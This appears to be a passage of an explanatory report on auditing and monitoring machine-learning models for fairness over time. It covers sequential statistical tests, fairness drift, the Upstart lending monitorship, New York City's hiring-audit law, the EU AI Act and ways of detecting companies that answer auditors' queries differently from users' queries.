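At the 5% level, 1/α is 20. Suppose the model selects 60% of group A and 30% of group B, and for simplicity the bet stays at 0.2. The wealth grows by a fifth when the model selects only the person from A, shrinks by a fifth when it selects only the person from B, and otherwise stays the same. A typical run of 60 pairs has about 25 wins, 7 losses and 28 ties. The wealth is then 1.2²⁵ × 0.8⁷, or just over 20, so the test rejects fairness.

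If the model is fair, wins and losses balance on average, so no way of choosing bets or deciding when to stop can raise the gambler's average wealth above the initial 1. Let p be the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20. A gambler who stops at that point has at least 20 with probability p and never has less than zero, so the average wealth is at least 20p. Since the average cannot exceed 1, p is at most 1/20. This 5% limit applies over the monitor's whole life, so the team may look at any time and as often as it likes.

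The test also works if the population or the model changes. It then starts from the assumption that the gap is zero at every point in time. Chugg and colleagues prove that the test will eventually detect a gap that opens and then stays above a minimum size. If the gap is half as large, the test needs somewhat more than four times as many pairs to detect it. The test is not guaranteed to detect a gap that opens and then closes, such as one that appears only in winter.

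With enough data, the basic test will reject a model over a trivial gap. To tolerate a gap of up to ε, the team runs two bets, one for each direction of the gap, and subtracts ε from the difference in decisions each time. It rejects the model if the wealth from either bet reaches 2/α, which is 40 at the 5% level. The test can also use data that over-represent some people, provided the team knows or can estimate how likely each person was to enter the sample. Correcting for over-representation usually slows detection.

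Chugg and colleagues compared the betting test with repeated ordinary tests on records of credit defaults, health insurance and the US census. Uncorrected ordinary tests occasionally detected an unfair model sooner, but only at settings where they also wrongly rejected fair models more than half the time. A corrected version, which halved the permitted error with each new batch of data, was usually slower than the betting test. In another experiment, they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps. The corrected ordinary test sometimes exceeded its permitted rate of false alarms, while the betting test did not.

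These experiments are good evidence against repeating an ordinary test, but they don't show that betting is better than CUSUM or other methods designed for data that arrives continuously. CUSUM limits how often false alarms occur and discards old fluctuations, which suits day-to-day supervision. The betting test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, which matters more if an alarm leads to a formal accusation.

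### AVOIR

*Online Fairness Auditing through Iterative Refinement* (Maneriker, Burley and Parthasarathy, 2023) presents AVOIR, a program that monitors a fairness claim written as a formula, such as "the ratio of selection rates is at least 0.8". AVOIR keeps a range for each rate in the formula that stays valid however often the user checks it. It combines these ranges and stops once it can determine whether the claim is true. The separate ranges also help the user see which group's rate caused a violation.

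AVOIR divides the total risk of error between the ranges according to how much data there is on each group. In one example, a model selects 80% of 1,550 people in one group and 50% of 310 in another, and the auditor accepts a 10% risk of error. AVOIR can establish that the true gap in selection rates exceeds 10 percentage points, whereas a method that divides the risk equally cannot. The advantage is tiny here, since the equal split would need less than 1% more data to reach the same conclusion.

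### Outcomes that arrive late or never

The team can't calculate error rates until it knows the true outcomes, which may take 30 days for a surgical complication and years for a loan. In the meantime, it can watch inputs, selection rates and early signs such as missed payments. An early sign is useful only if it predicts the final outcome equally well for each group, which the team can check on older cases.

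An organization never observes some outcomes, such as whether people a lender rejected would have repaid or whether files a welfare office did not investigate contain errors. One remedy is to check a random sample of these cases. Suppose an office receives 10,000 applications, investigates the 1,000 that its model flags, and also checks 180 of the remaining 9,000 at random. If nine of the 180 contain errors, each represents 50 applications, so the model missed about 450 cases. The 95% confidence interval is wide, roughly 160 to 740, and estimates for separate groups would be even less certain. Random checks also subject people to investigation when nobody suspects them, so the office should make the checks as light as possible.

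Missing group data cause similar problems. If only some people state their race, the team may mistake a change in who answers for a change in how the model treats people. The team should therefore track the response rate along with the disparity.

Decisions can also change the outcomes that the team later uses to judge the model. Suppose a hospital model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would die without extra care, and the staff save 20 of those 40. The records then show only 20 deaths among the 100 flagged patients, so the model seems less accurate because the extra care prevented deaths. If staff respond faster to alerts about one group, more of that group's alerts will look mistaken. A new model trained on these records may underestimate how much attention such patients need.

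Evaluators can avoid part of this problem by comparing the model's predictions with outcomes from before staff could see the predictions. *Equity signals from a deployed early warning model* evaluated CHARTwatch, a warning system for hospital wards, using data from such a period and from late 2020 to mid-2022, when the system was in use. It compared predictions, care and outcomes by age, sex, homelessness and type of neighbourhood. But a historical comparison becomes less reliable as patients and treatments change.

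### Ten years of fairness drift in surgical models

Disparities can change over time because a model's performance changes more for one group than for another, which researchers call fairness drift. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) looked for it in 1,739,666 operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. Their models, based on a risk calculator that surgeons have used for over ten years, predicted death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They trained the models on records from 2013 and tested them on every quarter from 2014 to 2023. All the tests used past records, so the predictions did not affect anyone's care.

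They also ran a version of each model with automatic maintenance. A program compared predicted risks with actual outcomes for all patients together and recalibrated the model when the match deteriorated. The table shows the difference in accuracy between women and men:

| Predicted outcome | Women's lead in accuracy in 2013 | Change without updates | Number of updates | Change with updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
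| Death | 12.5 points | Grew | 2 | Grew less |
| Readmission | 9.6 points | Grew | 6 | Stayed near its original size |
| Pneumonia | 9.0 points | Grew | 4 | Grew about as much |

The models were more accurate for women, but women had fewer complications, so a model could be right about most of them by predicting a low risk. Among patients who developed pneumonia, the model's detection rate was 18 percentage points lower for women than for men. For readmission, the difference was 14 points. A hospital that monitored only accuracy would have missed these gaps and concluded that the models served women better.

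The pneumonia model's accuracy also fell faster for Black patients than for White patients. Updates improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the new gap. Without updates, the gap between women and men in calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk, narrowed. Updates improved the predictions for men more than those for women, which left a wider gap. That was hardly a reason to avoid the updates, since the gap had narrowed without them because the predictions for men got worse.

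These results show that maintaining a model for the whole population does not reliably maintain fairness. The evidence for any single trend is weaker, because Davis and colleagues tested many metrics without fully correcting for multiple comparisons, although they used a stricter significance threshold of 1%. Even this huge dataset had little data on some groups. It contained about 3,700 operations on women per quarter after 2013. At the overall pneumonia rate of 2.3%, at most about 86 of these women would have developed pneumonia, and the standard error for the share of cases the model caught would be about 5 percentage points. Racial groups other than Black and White patients were too small to analyse.

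### Models that someone else changes

An organisation that buys access to a language model may not know when the supplier changes it. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested how long an audit of such a model remains accurate. In audits in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, Facchini asked models from five providers whether to invest in a start-up and how much. The founders differed only in name, which signalled gender and origin, and in university. The three audits used 248,400 model calls in total.

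Of the four models in the first audit, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name a year later. Facchini sent it the same prompts. On average, it offered founders from elite universities €16,950 more than other founders in 2025 and €12,966 more in 2026. A premium for French names over White American ones disappeared. A joint test of nine such effects found an overall change (p = 0.005). But the study used only 36 founder names, and after allowing for this and for the number of tests, Facchini could not confirm a change in any one effect. The 2025 records also don't show which model answered, so the cause remains unknown.

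All the models favoured founders from elite universities in all three audits of the original pitch, but the preference could appear differently in newer models. DeepSeek's original model gave funded founders from elite universities €30,435 more than other funded founders, and its successor gave them only €9,403 more. But the gap in the chance of receiving any money grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. A fund that monitored only the amounts would have recorded a large improvement and missed this increase.

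Facchini also examined the providers' published policies, which set notice periods of zero to six months for withdrawing a model. No contract guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same. OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice of a withdrawal, although their policies stated six. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash and announced the switch in its online changelog.

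Facchini recommends that customers use a fixed version of a model where one exists, record which model answered each request, and repeat the audit after any announced change. Recording the model's name is not enough, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 showed a larger preference for elite universities after five weeks under the same name. Customers can also send a fixed set of test cases at regular intervals. They should first repeat the set several times to learn how much the answers normally vary, because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol's answers changed as much between the two halves of one audit as they did over the following five weeks.

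### What an audit can guarantee about an updated model

An outside auditor has a related problem when a company plans to replace its model after the audit. Yan and Zhang's method covers only replacements that give the same answers on the audited inputs, which rules out most useful updates. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) allows the answers to change as long as the gap in selection rates between groups stays the same.

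In this setting, the auditor receives a random sample of the old model's decisions and a description of the class of models from which the company will choose the new one. A weak audit estimates the old model's gap and finds one model in the class whose gap is as close to it as possible. A strong audit finds every such model, which gives the company a list of permitted replacements.

For a class of M models, a permitted error of ε and a risk of failure of δ, the number of decisions that a weak audit needs is of the order of

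(18 / ε²) × ln(8M / δ)

With ε and δ both at 0.05, the formula gives about 86,000 decisions for 1,000 possible models and 136,000 for a million. As in the bias bounty framework, the number of decisions depends much more on the precision than on the number of models.

Many classes are infinite because a model's internal numbers can take any value. Ajarra and Basu therefore introduce the SP dimension, named after statistical parity, or equal selection rates. It measures how many different patterns of discrimination a class can produce on a sample of people from both groups. Suppose a model uses two features and separates acceptances from rejections with a straight line. It can divide three suitably placed people in eight ways, but only five count as different patterns of discrimination. Ajarra and Basu prove that a weak audit is possible only if the SP dimension is finite, and that the number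 of decisions needed grows roughly in proportion to it.

They also prove that neither kind of audit is possible if, for any group size, the class of models can produce every pattern of decisions on some group of that size. The company could then keep every answer the auditor has seen and change the rest. Real models have a limited number of parameters and are usually not this flexible, but auditing a large neural network may still require an impractical number of decisions.

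In small experiments, Ajarra and Basu replaced a logistic regression with a neural network or a random forest. With 1,000 decisions, the estimated gap was wrong by 2.3 percentage points on COMPAS and by 0.8 points on student records. They checked only a sample of the possible replacements, because checking every member of an infinite class is generally infeasible.

Like Yan and Zhang's guarantee, this one does not cover error rates and holds only while the population stays the same, so the company still has to monitor an approved replacement. The guarantee also preserves the old model's gap, so if that gap was 15 points, every permitted replacement will have a gap of about 15 points.

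## Governance: who tests, who checks and what follows from a failure

Monitoring achieves little unless someone has set the largest tolerable gap and has the authority to act when a model exceeds it. In Amsterdam, the Participation Council could only advise against Smart Check, while the city's head of social affairs had the power to stop it.

### Roles inside an organisation

A welfare office could divide the work as follows. The head of the service chooses the metric and the limit, because that choice depends on which harms matter most. Developers build and repair the model. Testers who do not report to the developers measure each version on data that the developers have not used. A named manager outside the development team can refuse a release, so that developers cannot waive the limit when a deadline is close. The office records the metric and the limit, the date they were set, the results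 for every version and group, the repairs that developers tried and rejected, and the reasons for each release.

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, set out a fuller procedure for companies that audit their own products before launch. It has five stages:

1. **Scoping.** The auditors compare the intended use with the company's stated principles and ask who could be harmed.
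2. **Mapping.** They establish who built which part, interview the engineers and start a list of foreseeable failures.
3. **Artifact collection.** They use a checklist to confirm that the product team has documented the data and the model, and testing waits until it has.
4. **Testing.** They try to make the system fail, then rate each risk by its likelihood and severity.
5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the company's principles and write a repair plan together with the engineers.

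Everything goes into a design history file, an idea borrowed from medical device makers, so that later readers can work out who decided what and why.

Two hypothetical products show how the outcome can vary. The first is a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. The documentation for its training photographs shows that 78% of the people are 45 or younger, so the company might retrain the model on more varied faces and let customers choose whether to turn the feature on. The second is a tool that screens reports of child abuse. The company might cancel this project because a false alarm may separate a family and a missed case may lead to a child's death.

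Raji and colleagues do not specify how close two groups' results must be, but suggest that companies develop limits similar to the tolerable risk levels used in safety engineering. In their procedure, auditors inform the decision to launch, but the company's leaders make it. The auditors also work for the company they audit, which makes it hard for them to be independent. Both examples are hypothetical, so they illustrate the procedure but do not show that it reduces harm.

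### Two pilot audits and the triggers for a new one

Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024) tried a similar procedure on two real systems in *Pragmatic auditing*. They divide a model's life into the phases of formalisation, data management, model management and deployment. Each step has an owner and required documents, and the critical phases end in a justified decision to go ahead or stop.

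The first system recommended settings for a safety-relevant motor. Engineers saw a ranked list, chose an option and applied it by hand. The auditors found that the interface did not clearly show how uncertain the recommendations were, and that nobody logged which option the engineers chose. They suggested shuffling the list in a trial to test whether engineers relied too much on the ranking, choosing the top option even when a better one was lower down. The auditors also asked for written limits on acceptable performance. By then, the system was nearly ready for sale and some of the data and models from its development were no longer accessible.

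The second was GARMI, a research robot that helps elderly people with rehabilitation exercises. A camera films the patient's face, and the robot stops if a model detects pain. This audit came too early, because the team had not yet documented its data and models well enough. The auditors listed what the team should record and postponed the fairness review to a later round.

Neither pilot measured a disparity, so the pilots show what makes a system auditable but not whether audits make it fairer. Benbouzid and colleagues conclude that auditors should start early, when records are easy to create. They also warn that auditing a system against its developers' own specifications can miss whatever the developers overlooked.

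At the end of an audit, the auditor defines what will trigger the next one, which can be a date or an event, such as use in a new social setting or a build-up of complaints. Complaints are a weak trigger on their own because people who do not know a model assessed them cannot complain about it. A change of model should also be a trigger. The organisation must carry out the repairs from the last audit before the next one starts. Between audits, the system can test itself, for example by calculating a fairness measure after every batch of decisions and recording each failure.

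### The Upstart monitorship

One of the most detailed public records of an outside audit concerns Upstart, a US company whose models assess and price personal loans for banks and investors. The models used unusual data, including where applicants had studied. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that applicants who had attended universities serving mainly Black or Hispanic students paid more for loans than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed the finding.

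That December, Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. Two other firms supplied technical and statistical help. Upstart paid for the work, according to American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?*

Before testing began, Upstart switched from grouping universities by their students' average admission test scores to grouping them by their graduates' average income. It also adjusted the incomes so that universities where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial group had the same average as the rest.

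The monitor first looked for proxies and found no quantitative evidence that any single input acted as a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age. Some inputs predicted whether a borrower was 62 or older, as credit data often do because they measure lengths of time, but the monitor found no evidence that this was the main reason they helped predict repayment. The method could not examine combinations of inputs that the model formed internally, so proxies may still have existed.

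The monitor then compared approval rates without adjusting for creditworthiness. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), the third of four reports, found that Black applicants' approval rate was less than 0.90 times that of White applicants. The 0.90 limit is stricter than the four-fifths rule. Women and Hispanic applicants also had lower approval rates, but their ratios stayed above the limit. The public version leaves out the exact figures to protect Upstart's commercial secrets.

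The gap did not prove a violation of the law, but it obliged the monitor to search for a less discriminatory alternative. It removed different combinations of inputs, changed the training settings and rejected any model that created a substantial new disparity for another group. It focused on two candidates:

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
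| Loans accepted by applicants | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit of lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Both candidate models approved more Black applicants, and Model 4 raised every group's ratio to at least 0.90. Upstart would have earned more in fees, while the banks and investors would have borne the expected loss. The profit figures assume that Upstart's own model predicted repayment perfectly, but the monitor found that all three models overestimated defaults.

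The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart replaced its model before the analysis was finished. Recommending a variant of an outdated model would have been pointless, so the monitor asked Upstart to apply the same method to every future update.

### The dispute over equal accuracy

Upstart and the monitor could not agree on how much accuracy an alternative model may lose. Both measured error by cross-validation, which divides past loans into equal parts and tests the model on each part after training it on the others. The monitor used the variation in results between parts to calculate an "Uncertainty Interval" around the average error of Upstart's model. The interval extended 10 points either side of that average, which gives it a 68% chance of containing the average from a new set of test parts. Model 2's error fell inside the interval, but Model 4's did not.

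Upstart compared the two models on the same parts and asked whether the average difference was statistically significant. An invented example shows how the methods can disagree:

| Part of the data | Error, old model | Error, alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480 | 486 | 6 |
| 2 | 490 | 494 | 4 |
| 3 | 500 | 505 | 5 |
| 4 | 510 | 516 | 6 |
| 5 | 520 | 524 | 4 |
| Average | 500 | 505 | 5 |

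The standard error of the old model's average is about 7 points, so the alternative's 505 is within the monitor's interval of 493 to 507. But the alternative is worse on every part, and the standard error of the difference is only about 0.4 points. The alternative is clearly less accurate by Upstart's method.

Upstart argued that it depends on money from banks and investors, who are highly sensitive to errors in predicted risk. Nat Hoopes, its head of public policy, told American Banker that regulators had given no sign that they were comfortable with less accurate predictions of default, and he recalled the subprime mortgage crisis. Upstart also said that its own stricter approach could still reduce disparities substantially. The monitor did not verify this claim.

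The monitor replied that a small difference in testing may disappear in practice. In one experiment, an alternative did 8.9 points worse than a baseline on loans from the same period as the training data, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from the following quarter. This is weak evidence, because the experiment used a simplified model and let some information from later loans influence the choice of inputs. The monitor's stronger, broader argument is that developers tune the existing model to do as well as possible on the chosen measure, so alternatives usually do slightly worse on it. A lender that insists on equal performance will therefore rarely adopt an alternative, and Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the final report, calls such a search "window-dressing".

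The law did not settle the matter. Under official commentary on the US credit rules, the test was whether a lender's need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by means with less disparate impact. Some courts have required an alternative to be "equally effective", while others have required only that it serve the lender's needs. The monitor accepted that a court might side with Upstart.

Upstart's paired comparison is the better test of whether an alternative is less accurate, because it removes the variation that affects both models. It does not show whether the loss matters, and neither does the monitor's interval. That interval shrinks as the number of test results grows, from 10 points with five results to about 5 points with the 15 that Upstart used. More testing alone could therefore reduce the loss of accuracy a lender has to accept. A more sensible rule would fix the largest tolerable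 loss in advance, then use the paired comparison to check that an alternative stays within it. Some lenders already do something similar. If they tolerate a 5% decline in a model's performance between development and later data, they accept the same decline in a fairer alternative.

Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations. It now tests for disparities before every model update and searches for alternative models when a ratio falls below 0.90. It also developed a search method that uses an adversary, but planned to use it mainly when a ratio falls below 0.80 because of the resources it requires. The monitorship ended in March 2024 with the dispute unresolved. Because the arrangement was voluntary, the monitor could publish its disagreement but could not impose its standard.

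### What the rules require

Laws differ in whether they require an organisation to test again and whether it must do anything about the result:

| Rules | Test before use | Further tests | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's hiring law | Independent audit | Every year | Publication only |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mostly the provider's own assessment | Continuous monitoring, and a new assessment after a substantial change | Correct, withdraw or disable the system |
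| US medical devices with an approved change plan | Review by the regulator | Before each planned update | Do not release the update |
| California's employment rules | Not required | Not required, but recent tests can help in court | The response can count in court |
| US federal discrimination law | No general duty | No general duty | Possible lawsuit |

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* allows an employer to use certain automated hiring or promotion tools only if an independent auditor has tested them within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The auditor compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. The law sets no pass mark and requires no repair, so an employer can publish poor results every year and keep using the tool. It also doesn't require a new audit when a vendor updates the model during the year.

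Few audits are public. *Null Compliance*, a 2024 investigation of 391 employers, found audit reports from only 18. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected all 44 reports they could find by early November 2024 and found audits for about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. These figures do not measure the rate of violations, because the law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. A missing report may therefore mean a violation or a tool outside the law, the ambiguity that gives *Null Compliance* its title. The same discretion may explain why nearly all the published ratios were above 0.80, since an employer with a bad result can decide that the law does not cover its tool.

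New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law. The State Comptroller examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*) and called its enforcement "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the department had found one (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The department had the most difficulty when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the Comptroller's summary (reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025).

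Enforcement may become stricter. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a department with a new commissioner, more staff and a new analytics division. The department's early priorities include algorithmic decision-making, and the firm advises companies to list their automated employment tools now.

### The EU AI Act and its standards

The EU AI Act more explicitly requires repeated checks. Its high-risk category includes systems used for hiring, credit scoring and deciding eligibility for public benefits. Providers, the companies that develop such systems or sell them under their own name, must keep identifying and reducing risks throughout a system's life. They must test each system before sale against metrics and thresholds they set in advance, examine their data for bias, and make the system suitably accurate and robust. Once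 it is in use, they must collect and analyse data on its performance.

For most high-risk uses outside regulated products, the provider checks its own compliance without an outside auditor and repeats the check only after a substantial modification. Public bodies and some private users, including lenders that assess credit, must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use and update that assessment if the facts change. A provider that learns its system breaks the rules must correct it or take it out of use. Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

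These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The digital omnibus, a set of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves that date to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market generally come under the duties only if their design later changes significantly, which could discourage a company from making a major repair to an old model. Public authorities face a separate deadline.

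Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European standards bodies sent a draft on quality management, prEN 18286, out for public comment in October 2025 and have worked on another about bias. Once the EU officially recognises a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Organisations can already seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, which calls for internal audits at planned intervals. The certificate covers how an organisation manages its models, so it does not show that any particular model treats groups equally.

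### Federal retreat and state rules in the United States

US federal policy has moved away from disparate impact, the legal doctrine behind the search for less discriminatory alternatives. In 2023 an official of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises lenders, called rigorous searches for such alternatives a critical part of complying with fair-lending law. In April 2025 an executive order told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, and that November the Bureau moved to remove the doctrine from its credit rules. In June 2026 an opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel extended the policy change to employment guidelines.

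These steps make federal action less likely, but they do not repeal the statutes. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court accepted such claims in housing in 2015. Private claimants can still sue, but it remains unclear who is liable when an employer buys its model from a vendor. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes *Mobley v. Workday* as a test of whether applicants can bring discrimination claims against the vendor.

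States can also act. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest, which had allegedly failed to test its lending models for disparate impact. Earnest settled without a court finding that the models had such an impact.

California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, encourage employers to test automated systems for bias without requiring it. A court may consider whether an employer tested, how recent and thorough the tests were, and how the employer responded to the results. An old test with no repair is therefore weaker evidence than a recent one that led to a change. AB 1405, a California bill introduced in 2025, would have AI auditors enrol with the state and let the public report misconduct by them.

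### Pre-approved changes to medical devices

The US rules for medical devices come closest to regulating a whole round of repair. A significant change to a device normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which could slow each retraining. Since December 2022, manufacturers have been able to submit a predetermined change control plan with their devices. FDA guidance recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how they will be developed and tested, and assess their benefits and risks.

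Suppose a model detects a disease in scans, and its maker plans to retrain it on images from new hospitals. The plan could require that the model still find at least 90% of cases overall and 87% in each listed patient group. If an update meets both limits and the plan's other conditions, the maker can release it without another submission. If the update finds 94% of cases overall but only 80% in one group, the maker must not release it under the plan.

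Because the maker sets these limits before seeing the results, it cannot choose a convenient metric afterwards. But the maker runs the later tests itself, and the plan protects only the groups it lists, and only if they have enough patients to measure. A change outside the plan may need a new review. Similarly, under the EU AI Act, changes to a system that continues to learn after sale do not count as substantial modifications if the provider specified and assessed them in advance.

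### Who pays the auditor, and what the auditor can see

An auditor who depends on a company for future work has a reason to avoid harsh findings. New York City bars auditors who helped develop or use the tool being audited, or who have a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but the audited company can still pay the fee. Upstart also paid its monitor, and Meta paid the firm that checked its advertising system. Upstart's monitor still published a serious disagreement with the company. Upstart's critics had a say in the monitor's appointment, and the agreement provided for public reports. Both make it harder to hide an unwelcome result. A regulator could go further by assigning auditors and paying them from a fee on all regulated companies.

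Auditors' access matters as much as their pay. Employees can inspect training data and rejected versions of a model, which few outsiders see. Benbouzid and colleagues distinguish evidence that a company discloses, such as a report on its data, from evidence that auditors obtain by running their own experiments. An auditor who has only the company's disclosures must trust that they are correct and complete.

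Upstart gave its monitor unusually broad access, but the safeguards for confidential data made the tests much slower than a company's internal tests would have been. Even with full access, the monitor could not have determined how many rejected applicants would have repaid.

### When an audited model gives different answers

A company that recognises an auditor's queries can answer them differently from its users' queries. The audit results then don't describe the model that users get, however many queries the auditor sends. Yan and Zhang's guarantee does not cover this case.

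*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) examines whether auditors can detect such manipulation using cases whose correct answers they already know. For example, an auditor of a content filter might collect posts that the filter should clearly allow or remove. If the company alters its answers to make two groups' removal rates look equal, some altered answers will probably be wrong. An error rate well above that of other good models would be a warning sign.

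The auditor has to keep these test cases private. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a company that knows what the auditor expects can always find answers that look both fair and honest. Public benchmarks are therefore a poor basis for this check. Private cases don't help either if their correct answers show no gap between the groups, because answers altered to look fair may then match the correct answers better than the company's honest answers do.

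In simulations with census records and photographs of celebrities, a dishonest company could often hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points. The researchers then increased the number of audit cases from 100 to 5,000 and set the warning level using the accuracy of the best available models. The gap a company could hide shrank towards zero for smile detection, an easy task on which good models make similar numbers of errors. In the other three tests, a company could still hide some of the gap. On a difficult task, honest companies' models also make many errors, so a few altered answers do not stand out.

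An auditor with legal powers can check more directly by drawing a random sample from the log of real decisions and comparing it with the answers given during the audit. The company must not be able to edit the log without being noticed, which an outside party could ensure by receiving regular copies. Continued sampling would also reveal whether the company changes the model after the audit.
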